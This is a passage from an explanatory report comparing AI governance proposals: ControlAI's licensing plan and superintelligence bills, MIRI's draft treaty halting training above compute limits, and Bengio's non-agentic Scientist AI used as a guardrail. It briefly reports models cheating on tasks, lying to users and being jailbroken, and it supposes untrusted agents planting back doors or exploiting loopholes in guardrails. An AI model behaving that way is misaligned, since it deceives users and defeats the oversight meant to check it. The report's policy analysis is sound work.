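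A company can try to filter chemistry out of its training data, but proving that the model has inferred none from billions of pages of other text is much harder. A model ignorant of chemistry would also be little use in medicine. Still, this condition demands less than Aguirre's top licensed tier, which requires developers to show alignment with human values. This condition only requires them to show that the model lacks particular abilities. If the model has one of those abilities, the developer has to argue that the model won't use it, and the regulator then has to judge alignment or safeguards.

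### The limit on general intelligence

The fourth condition keeps AI below superhuman level at general tasks. This rules out the most direct route to superintelligence, training ever larger and more capable models. With a reliable measure of intelligence, lawmakers could identify the dangerous level and set the limit well below it. No such measure exists, so Phase 2 makes a science of intelligence a condition for going further. Until then, ControlAI would judge AI systems by their computing power and by comparison with human workers.

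ControlAI proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP | A detailed plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres above 10^17 FLOP per second | Tracking hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Approval, which is automatic unless capabilities increase significantly |

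GPT-4 would have needed a training licence under A Narrow Path, by Aguirre's estimate of its compute, but DeepSeek-R1 would not have. Aguirre's own scheme would only require companies to report a training run the size of GPT-4's. The application licence addresses a weakness in his scheme by requiring anyone who writes software that turns a licensed model into an agent to get approval. The regulator could revoke licences, delete systems and pursue criminal charges against offenders, and its four prohibitions would apply even to models below the thresholds.

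Compute is a poor guide to what an AI system can do when developers find better algorithms or let a model work for longer on each answer. Miotti would therefore give AI systems the same tasks as people who work remotely. If a system outperformed them, the regulator would treat it as if it had crossed a compute threshold. Governments would still have to devise the test, and Miotti compares the present state of such testing to the early study of temperature, when people put one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noted the difference. Much would depend on which jobs the test covered, because the coding agents of late 2026 might beat many remote programmers and still fail at other remote work.

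The plan would also cap the total computing power of each data centre to lengthen breakout time, the arms control term for how long a violator would need to produce what is banned. For AI, this is roughly the number of operations in the training run divided by the speed of the site. A site that runs at 10^17 FLOP per second, or about 100 H100 chips, would need 10^8 seconds, or just over three years, for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A site a thousand times faster would need little more than a day. Real training takes longer because chips rarely work at full speed, but the faster site would still finish far sooner.

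Someone could spread one training run across several sites, though Miotti expects slow connections to make this inefficient. Better algorithms are a bigger problem. Leahy and Alfour's essay for ControlAI, *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, cites an estimate that GPT-2 may originally have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73.

### The international bodies

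In Phase 1, an International AI Safety Commission, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of chips and check that each country enforced the safety conditions. Member states would also monitor one another. Companies could not release the most powerful models' weights, which are the numbers needed to run a copy.

Miotti answers the objection that the plan amounts to authoritarian control of technology by saying that nobody may build a nuclear weapon in a back garden either. He argues that if dangerous AI spread to every household, only far more intrusive surveillance could keep people safe. Inspecting a limited number of large data centres now would preserve more privacy.

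Inspection gives states little reason to join, so the plan adds a shared laboratory called GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. Its scientists could do more advanced work than private companies, under security like that used for military secrets, and members would share whatever proved safe. The Future of Life Institute interviewer asked whether a country such as Nigeria would receive the benefits, since many discoveries could also be used for harm. Miotti accepted that misuse would remain a danger and said that some results might go only to member governments. More useful discoveries are more likely to be restricted in this way, which weakens GUARD as an incentive to join.

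Miotti cites the IAEA, the Biological Weapons Convention and the rapid bans on human cloning as evidence that states can cooperate in this way. The Biological Weapons Convention is a discouraging precedent for verification, which matters most here. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

### How the treaty might fare in China

In 2025 a red-teaming exercise, a search for ways to make a plan fail, examined how ControlAI's treaty would work in China. The plan relies on national regulators independent enough from politics to halt a training run or dissolve a company. Chinese AI regulators follow the priorities of the state and the Party, and they tend to enforce rules in campaigns. Under pressure, a regulator might let a favoured laboratory under-report one training run and then another.

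Local officials could make this worse, because their superiors reward them for growth and investment. During China's 2013–2017 air pollution plan, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspection teams. A city might protect a prized AI company in the same way. The company could also train several models below the threshold on grey-market chips and merge them into a stronger one.

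Even if China signed in good faith, its interests could change. It still struggles to make the most advanced chips at scale, so it has something to lose by breaking an agreement, but it will have less to lose once it can supply itself. *A Narrow Path* waits until Phase 1 to deal with states that defect, which the exercise concluded was too late.

The exercise's main suggestion was to ask for competent regulators whose work outsiders can verify, and to drop the demand that they be independent. China already does something similar in civil nuclear power, where IAEA inspectors work alongside agencies within Party-led ministries. Negotiators could also offer rewards from the start, such as advanced chips with built-in controls or a senior role in GUARD.

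The last problem is at least as serious in the United States, which leads in AI and has less to gain from a treaty that holds the leader back. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins". With that attitude in Washington, a treaty designed only around Chinese weaknesses would fail.

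### From the plan to legislation

ControlAI followed the plan with a campaign strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, which is to write policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it, then brief everyone involved in making law and ask them to take a public position. ControlAI tried this first on British parliamentarians. In under three months, more than 20 of them, over a third of those it had briefed, backed its campaign.

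The number of supporters passed 100 in December 2025, counting members of both Houses of Parliament and of the devolved legislatures (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). In 2026 Miotti put it at more than 130. The campaign has also expanded to the United States, Canada and Germany.

These supporters have not all endorsed a 20-year ban. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security and calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Someone could sign that and still want Britain to build such systems under licence. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI. Others have gone further. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath thanked ControlAI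 for its support as he opened a January debate on an international moratorium, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament.

On 8 September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill in the House of Commons. The published draft defines superintelligence as AI that could seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It would be unsafe to wait for a system to demonstrate that ability, so much of the draft concerns "precursor skills" such as hacking, manipulating people and acquiring money without human direction. Deliberately making a model materially better at one of these would count as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the developer meant to do good. The maximum penalty is life in prison for a person, and £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover,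 whichever is greater, for a company.

The draft also obliges the government to seek a worldwide ban, and it sets no 20-year limit or other end date. The law would apply to one of the leading developers, Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, although Berger says Britain relies entirely on American and Chinese models. The bill is unlikely to pass. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, and *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government will not support this one but is exploring narrower measures.

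Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a similar bill in the United States on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* covers any AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That description fits the usual definitions of AGI, and a regulator might well apply it to models already on sale. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. It has little chance of passing because the president and the Republican majority in Congress oppose such limits. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal between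 Washington and Beijing, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that it preferred "a more measured approach".

ControlAI's position on acting alone is mixed. Leahy and Alfour think any country should ban superintelligence unilaterally, because an uncontrollable system is a danger to whoever builds it. But they oppose a ban on new data centres by the US alone, because it would weaken the country while its rivals carried on. They prefer agreements that take effect only once enough states have joined. Under the British draft, however, a ban on automated AI research would take effect three months after the bill became law, whether or not any other country had agreed to stop.

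## MIRI's proposed treaty: halting AI development until it can be done safely

The international phase of *A Narrow Path* depends on a treaty that both the United States and China would accept. Scher and colleagues drafted a fifteen-article treaty for MIRI that would limit how much computing anyone may use to train an AI, send inspectors into data centres, restrict some research, and permit military action as a last resort against anyone trying to build superintelligence.

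### Why an alignment institute wants a halt

MIRI was founded in 2000 and first worked on technical alignment research. In mid-2023 it began shifting to policy and public communication because it feared that companies would build superintelligence before anyone had solved the safety problems. Barnett and Scher (2025) estimate in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the research still needed could take decades, and add that the field lacks even a theoretical plan for solving the known problems with confidence.

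Part of the difficulty is that nobody can read a goal in the numbers that make up a trained model, or put one there by hand. Scher and colleagues also point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still trick leading models into giving answers their developers tried to prevent, and models sometimes cheat on tasks or lie to users. Harder problems may appear only when an AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure, which would rule out learning by trial and error.

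The failures of present models show that training is unreliable, but a model that cheats on a programming test is very different from one that would disempower humanity. MIRI's case therefore depends mostly on the claim that later mistakes could not be undone. If developers could catch and repair failures at every level of ability, unreliable training would be a much smaller problem.

Barnett and Scher regard loss of control as the default result of building superintelligence soon, but readers can support the proposed policy without sharing that view. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most gave a lower figure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe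 at 10–25%. Scher and colleagues argue that 10% would justify a halt, because the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

This is a good argument for some kind of drastic action. Whether that action should be a halt depends on how much a halt would lower the risk and what new risks it would bring. Someone could accept the 10% figure and still prefer another plan, so MIRI also has to show that the alternatives are worse.

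### Four futures

Barnett and Scher compare four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each for the risk that people lose control of AI, that criminals or terrorists misuse it, that great powers go to war over it, and that the world gets stuck with bad values or a permanent dictatorship.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
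| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The off switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that would let the world stop dangerous AI projects, and a halt means using it. Barnett and Scher ask governments to build the off switch first because too few people yet support a halt, and because countries could build the switch without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. For example, a government that cared only about terrorism might still want to know who was training powerful models.

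In a US national project, the American government would take charge of AI development at home, keep the technology from rivals, and race to superintelligence. It would then use its lead to stop competing projects and perhaps to impose American values. Barnett and Scher list seven ways for this to fail:

- China overtakes the United States.
- Dangerous AI spreads to terrorists or hostile states.
- Rivals respond with sabotage or war.
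- The technology stops improving.
- The AI is misaligned.
- Superintelligence fails to deliver a decisive advantage, for example because it can't overcome nuclear deterrence.
- Officials use the AI to seize power, or cannot use it for fear of abuse.

If each of the seven failures had an independent 20% chance, the project would avoid them all only about one time in five. The real failures are neither independent nor equally likely, but the project still needs a lot to go right. MIRI also doubts that the winner would keep its power, because a misaligned superintelligence would take that power.

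In the light-touch future, companies make most of the decisions, as they do now. Barnett and Scher expect the companies to race, foreign spies to steal their models, and terrorists to use powerful models that developers have released openly. They doubt that defensive technology can keep up, though some people hope it will. Biological weapons, for example, seem much easier to make than to stop. Barnett and Scher also expect governments to step in once AI becomes important to national security, so this future may not last.

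The last future is a standoff like Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage. Each state would have to be able to see what its rivals were doing and disrupt it before they succeeded. AI companies would need enough security to keep out terrorists, but not so much that foreign spies couldn't get in. If the rivals stopped fearing each other, they might still rush to superintelligence for profit. Barnett and Scher are less certain about this future than about the others. They note that if the rivals agreed to inspections and cut back their data centres, the standoff would start to resemble an off switch.

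The comparison favours the halt because the ratings mostly describe a halt that works. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" among its drawbacks, but the table doesn't rate a halt that governments adopt and then abandon, or that one of them secretly breaks. The low rating for the risk of war is especially doubtful, since MIRI's agreement would authorise attacks on data centres.

### The limits on training

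The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI that "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the agreement limits training compute instead. It would treat any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

Under the draft's limits, the largest cluster that anyone could run without monitoring would be 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. If each chip ran at half that speed in practice, the cluster would perform 8 × 10^15 operations a second. It would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24.

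| Training run | Rule | Time to reach the limit on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | About two weeks |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring | About four years |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned | Nearly five months |
| Any training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned | About four years |

Scher and colleagues give half these times for the main limits, about a week and two years, because they assume an 8-bit format that doubles the chips' speed. In either case, a hobbyist is unlikely to cross the lower limit by accident, and somebody with a small secret cluster would need years to cross the upper one. The limit on further training is easier to break. In nearly five months, 16 chips could give a powerful existing model all the extra training the draft allows, and any training beyond that would be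 illegal.

The ban would stop companies from repeating training runs they have already completed. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the limit and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took five. Aguirre estimates that GPT-4 took about twenty times the limit. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's, and *A Narrow Path* would license training runs at ten times MIRI's limit.

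MIRI doesn't think the models of 2025 were dangerous enough to justify a ban, but it set the limit below the compute used to train them. It did so because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and better algorithms could reduce that amount. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares setting the limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible response is to brake. It admits that even a limit of 10^24 FLOP would be a gamble. A training run of that size costs only about a million dollars, so the ban would affect far more than the largest companies.

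People could go on using any model that existed when the agreement began, including those above the limit. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models were above it, and anyone could already download many of them, so governments could not have recalled those. The limit on further training is meant to stop people from turning old models into much stronger ones. The agreement also allows exemptions for work such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests, some of which could use more than 10^24 FLOP under supervision.

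Keeping the old models made more sense when MIRI wrote the draft. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing AIs could do much to advance superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on the training of new ones. AI now does a growing share of the research at leading companies. Under an agreement signed today, inspectors would also need to monitor how people used existing models, which Scher and colleagues warned would be more intrusive and might be impossible.

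### Finding the chips and watching the researchers

Governments would have 120 days from the agreement taking effect to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and house it in a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

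Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. At the speed assumed above, a hidden site with 1,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 23 days. The treaty is therefore weakest against clusters large enough to break the ban in a month but small enough to stay hidden. MIRI concedes that its 16-chip limit probably can't be monitored reliably.

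New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors would track each AI chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The council could also limit yearly production to keep any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

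At the declared sites, inspectors would have to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one. They could use cameras, power readings and declarations, and check the declarations by rerunning some of the work. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so slow cables could prevent training. If inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. Scher (2025) acknowledged in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the plan, that it is hard to distinguish harmless from dangerous AI work.

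A company that wanted to train a model between the two main limits would have to hand over its code, show officials its data, and use only approved methods. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be at the site and agree in writing before training began. These rules would apply to a French software company as much as to OpenAI, unless it had an exemption.

The agreement would also restrict research, because Scher and colleagues expect better algorithms to make any limit on chips less effective over time. The restrictions would cover better methods for training general AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and improvements to AI chips and their manufacture. An international technical body would decide which of this research governments must monitor and which they must ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on narrow uses such as drug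 discovery would remain legal as long as it did not make AI more generally capable.

To enforce these rules, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They cite a centre founded in 1994 that gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Large secret projects would probably attract attention, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers might work on a new kind of AI unnoticed.

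### Two governments in charge

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, another developer might reach the same point in a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover the whole world, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an executive council that decides everything unanimously, and each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the council's approval.

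Under MIRI's plan, American inspectors would work in Chinese data centres and Chinese inspectors in American ones, and both countries would keep spying on each other. Because this relies only on each government's distrust of the other, it deals with one weakness in ControlAI's plan, which would need independent Chinese regulators.

The veto creates a different weakness. A member that suspected a secret project could request a challenge inspection, a visit at 24 hours' notice, but the council would have to approve it unanimously. Either country could therefore apparently block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies or threaten to act alone.

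The agreement would allow a member to use cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data centre, provided that it had credible evidence and that the action was necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the member would first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council, and would take these steps only if those failed. It would have to explain its actions publicly, stop once the threat was over, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. Abecassis, a co-author, describes the arrangement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to former enemies who joined forces against a shared threat.

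The draft's precedents for using force include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons in either case. An American president who discovered a secret Chinese training run would face a much harder decision, as would a Chinese leader who discovered an American one. The threat of force is therefore more believable against smaller countries than against the two that lead in AI.

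Any country could leave after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making AI chips. It would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving. Scher and colleagues admit that such rules are hard to enforce, citing North Korea, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would let either country permanently shut down the other's chips.

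They do not expect anyone to sign the treaty soon. In mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to agree to a halt. As a possible starting point, they suggest a joint promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Hotlines, advance notice of large training runs and joint tests of inspection methods could follow.

### Whether AI could do the alignment research

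Many people who accept the danger would prefer a pause of a few years. On this view, developers should build AI roughly as capable as a human researcher, stop there, and have many copies work on alignment. They could then do research much faster than people, who might need decades. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, which it later disbanded, to automate alignment research, and the same goal is central to Anthropic's alignment work.

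Scher and colleagues think the plan might work if developers were far more careful than they are now, but they consider relying on it an irresponsible gamble. An early AGI may not be clever enough to solve the hard problems quickly. A more capable one would have a better chance but would be more dangerous if misaligned. Developers would need either an AI that already wanted to help or a way to get honest work out of one that did not. Scher and colleagues think both are unlikely and that it would be hard to know whether either had been achieved.

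An AI that can do alignment research can probably also do the research that makes AI more powerful. MIRI notes that OpenAI aims to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. If such systems spread, inspectors would find it much harder to enforce a ban on research, because a violator would no longer need to recruit scarce experts. Developers who waited for good automated researchers before pausing might no longer be able to pause effectively.

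Supporters of the shorter route reply that alignment research needs money, talented people, large computers and capable models to study, as well as time. MIRI's restrictions would limit several of these, so twenty years under a halt might achieve less than a few years of well-funded work with better AI. Developers could increase capability gradually and stop if they could no longer show that each system was under control. The systems would not need to be fully aligned, as long as people could restrict what they do and check their work.

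They also doubt that a halt would last. Some of them have run exercises in which participants play governments under such an agreement, and the agreement often broke down. If it were likely to collapse after ten years, the amount of alignment research done by then would matter a great deal. Supporters of the halt answer that the technical body could give safety researchers more computing power whenever they showed that an experiment needed it, and the draft does permit exemptions for safety tests. But researchers would need an exception to work on more capable models under MIRI's agreement, whereas such work would be the main purpose of the pause under the shorter route.

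The two sides disagree mainly about whether an AI can solve the hardest parts of alignment while still being weak enough for people to control. If so, MIRI's halt would keep researchers from using their best tool. Otherwise, the shorter route would end with AI that is too dangerous to use and too widespread to restrict. Present models' success at ordinary research tasks can't settle this, because it doesn't show that they could solve a problem that people don't yet know how to approach.

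Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how long alignment will take and because leaders could always end it early. This is reasonable if a long halt is about as easy to agree on and maintain as a short one. If governments would accept five years but refuse an open-ended commitment, insisting on one might leave the world with no pause.

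### The charge of authoritarianism

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers in their agreement. It would concentrate computing in places that the state watches, monitor the jobs of certain scientists, and make some ideas illegal to teach. A government could use the same powers to cut off computing for a newspaper that criticized it or to harass researchers it disliked. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues also suggest that countries might treat a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

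Scher and colleagues' main answer is that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they argue, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight. If the company managed to align it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, and nobody could remove them. Scher and colleagues add that many of the powers they propose already exist, since the American government inspects nuclear plants, restricts the publication of nuclear research, controls exports and carries out extensive surveillance. They would limit abuse by defining the new powers narrowly, requiring openness about their use, and sharing control between countries.

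The comparison with a handful of rulers applies only if a company succeeds in aligning its superintelligence. MIRI thinks that unlikely and expects extinction instead. Someone who shares that expectation may reasonably accept some risk of dictatorship to avoid extinction. Someone more hopeful about alignment has to compare two political dangers, and MIRI is less confident about that comparison in its publications. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of lock-in as medium for both the halt and the light-touch future, and they call central control of computing a major risk for authoritarianism. MIRI's *Summary* of the four futures, from April 2026, rates the risk as relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and higher if one country has already gained a decisive lead.

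Sharing control between the United States and China would make it harder for either to turn the international body against the other, but it would do little for a Chinese dissident or an American scientist whose own government misused its domestic powers. The draft would help somewhat, because it requires members to protect and grant asylum to whistleblowers who report violations. These protections cover people who report secret AI projects or similar dangers, so someone who revealed that officials were using the monitoring system to spy on political opponents might not qualify.

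Other countries would have little say. The council could amend the agreement for everyone by its own unanimous vote, while they could only make recommendations. A country that objected could leave, but only by giving up the computing power that its companies, hospitals and universities might depend on. The council could admit more members, which would spread this power, but each new member would gain a veto and make it harder to change the limits quickly.

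## Scientist AI: building systems that predict but do not pursue goals

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal for a Scientist AI would avoid superintelligent agents, but it would allow AI to become far more intelligent than people, provided that the AI had no goals of its own. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would stop people from training more capable models.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who won the 2018 Turing Award, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea. He also wants treaties and regulation. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he warned in September 2026 that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed guardrails like those on nuclear arms.

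### What makes a system an agent

Bengio and colleagues describe an agent as combining intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness. Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one state of the world to another when all else is equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimates whether a photo contains a cat or a dog has no such preference, but it would acquire one if its developers artificially gave cats twice as much weight.

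By this definition, a language model trained only to predict text has no goals. Companies then usually train it further to produce answers that people rate highly, which gives it goals. A user can also get goal-directed behaviour out of the original model by describing a person who wants something and asking what that person would write next.

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means to act on the world) to escape human control, so removing any one of them should prevent most such disasters. They would not limit the AI's intelligence, but they would remove its goal-directedness and also restrict its affordances, in case one measure fails. A Scientist AI could output only probabilities and explanations, though people might still act on them.

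### Theories and averages

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data and writes them as statements about causes and effects. An inference machine uses these theories to estimate the probability of any answer to any question.

The Scientist AI design separates the world model from the inference machine because knowing how something works is often much simpler than working out what follows from it. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. AlphaGo surpassed people by practising on games that it generated from the rules. Similarly, the world model could generate practice cases for the inference machine, which might then need much less real data than a language model does. When the design was proposed, nobody had shown this at the scale of leading AI systems, and the methods it would use had worked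 only for short theories in narrow fields.

The world model scores each theory by multiplying its prior by its likelihood. The prior is the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data, and it halves with every extra bit of information needed to state the theory. The likelihood is the probability of seeing the data if the theory is true. Dividing each score by the sum of all the scores gives the theory's posterior, its probability given the data.

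Suppose chemists have three theories about how the body breaks down a new drug, and they want to know whether a higher dose would injure a patient. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood | Product | Posterior | Chance of injury if true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 50% | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 30% | 10% |
| C | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 20% | 60% |

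Somebody who trusted the likeliest theory would put the risk at 1%. A Scientist AI would average over all three:

0.50 × 1% + 0.30 × 10% + 0.20 × 60% = 15.5%

Most of the risk comes from theory C, although C is the least likely to be true. Averaging does not always give a more cautious answer. If only theory A had predicted injury, the average would have been lower than A's estimate. The aim is calibration, meaning that about 15% of events given a 15% chance should happen.

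The accuracy of the average depends on the list of theories. If the world model did not include C, the posteriors of A and B would rise to 62.5% and 37.5%, and the estimated risk would fall to about 4.4%. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, since nobody can be sure they have found every peak without visiting every spot. They would give the system at least all the theories that human scientists have proposed.

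Real questions involve too many theories to average exactly, so a neural network has to approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to bring the approximation closer to the correct value, which would make the system safer as it grew. They contrast this with present models, where more training seems to increase deception. But more computing power cannot make up for missing evidence, and with poor data even the correct probability may be a bad guide.

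### Experiments, guardrails and safer AI

A Scientist AI could help scientists by suggesting experiments. In the drug example, a test for which all three theories predict the same result would not help the chemists tell which theory is correct. Suppose they test the dose on an animal and, under each theory, the animal is as likely to be injured as a patient would be. If the animal is injured, the probability of theory C rises from 20% to 77%. The system could look for experiments likely to shift the probabilities in this way, and people would decide whether to run them.

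Its second use is as a guardrail for AI agents. The agent proposes an action, and the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action would cause harm. If the estimate is above a threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Suppose a company tells its agent not to destroy important records, and the agent proposes deleting old server logs to free up space. The Scientist AI estimates an 80% chance that the rule covers only customer records, in which case the deletion has a 1% chance of breaking it. It estimates a 20% chance that the rule also covers logs, in which case the deletion has a 90% chance of breaking it. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 90%, or 18.8%. With a threshold of 5%, the guardrail would block the deletion, whereas a system that relied on the most likely reading of the rule would allow it. The company could also leave a margin for error, so that the guardrail blocks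 an action with an estimated risk of 4% if that estimate might be off by two percentage points.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the guardrail, which compares the risk of an accident if the system acts with the risk if it does nothing. If the chance of an accident is 1% when the system does nothing and 3% when it acts, acting roughly triples the odds, so a guardrail that allowed at most a doubling would block the action. The comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking actions because of risks that exist anyway, but it relies on doing nothing being the cautious choice, which it may not be for a system that runs a hospital ventilator.

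Small risks can also add up. The guardrail would allow an action that raised the odds of a disaster by only 10%. But a hundred such actions, each multiplying the odds by 1.1, would raise them nearly 14,000-fold, turning a one-in-a-million chance into more than 1%. The 2026 paper therefore sets a second limit on the total risk. Users of the guardrail would have to show that the limit on single actions keeps the total below this second limit, and the paper leaves open how to do so.

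The third use is research on safer AI, including whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. Bengio and colleagues do not assume that this is possible, but they think people may one day need such an agent to defend themselves against a rogue one. They would rather not ask an untrusted agent to design it, because that agent might hide a back door in the new agent's code that nobody could find.

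### Honesty in place of good goals

Bengio and colleagues propose training a system whose answers match the probabilities that the evidence supports, a narrower problem that replaces the problem of giving an agent good goals. Once the developers have fixed the prior and the data, each consistent question has one correct answer, even if nobody can compute it exactly, while no similar formula exists for good goals.

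Scientist AI's proponents call a system honest if it does not choose its answers for the effects they would have. Such a system can still be wrong, and it can predict how a liar would behave without lying itself.

A language model trained on text that includes lies, flattery and pleas for survival learns to produce similar text. The 2026 paper therefore proposes converting the training data before the system sees any of it. Measurements, program outputs and proofs would be entered as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody made a claim. For example, one record might be that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. That record is true even if the claim is false. During training, the system would have to consider the truth of the claim as one possible explanation of why somebody wrote it. It should give this claim a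 very low probability, because the claim conflicts with so much other evidence.

A user could then ask how likely a statement is to be true and get an estimate that is not just what a person would say. This depends on the system learning to distinguish what is true from what people say, including in fields such as politics and history, where its training data contain few certified facts. The 2026 paper assumes the system will learn this and says experiments must check the assumption. It lists what the conversion must achieve but does not provide a finished method.

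Human values still matter after this change, because a guardrail needs a definition of harm. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a definition that could withstand a determined search for loopholes would arguably solve alignment by itself. They reply that theirs need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail, and because the Predictor (their 2026 name for the part that answers questions) has no motive to exploit its gaps. That reply is fair for the Predictor alone, but a guardrail would often be checking a powerful agent that does have goals, and such an agent might well find harmful actions that the definition missed. Considering many interpretations of a rule would help, as it did with the server logs, but only if one of them covered the harm.

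### Whether goals could arise in training

A system might learn to pursue a goal that nobody gave it. For example, a system that developers rewarded for accurate forecasts over many years might learn to make the world more predictable, since that would also improve its score.

Bengio and colleagues try to prevent this by training the Predictor on a fixed dataset and never rewarding it for what happens after it answers. Developers could add new observations to the data for a later model, but they could not choose between two versions by checking which one's forecasts came true after release. This rule would be demanding for a business, because companies normally keep the versions that customers like.

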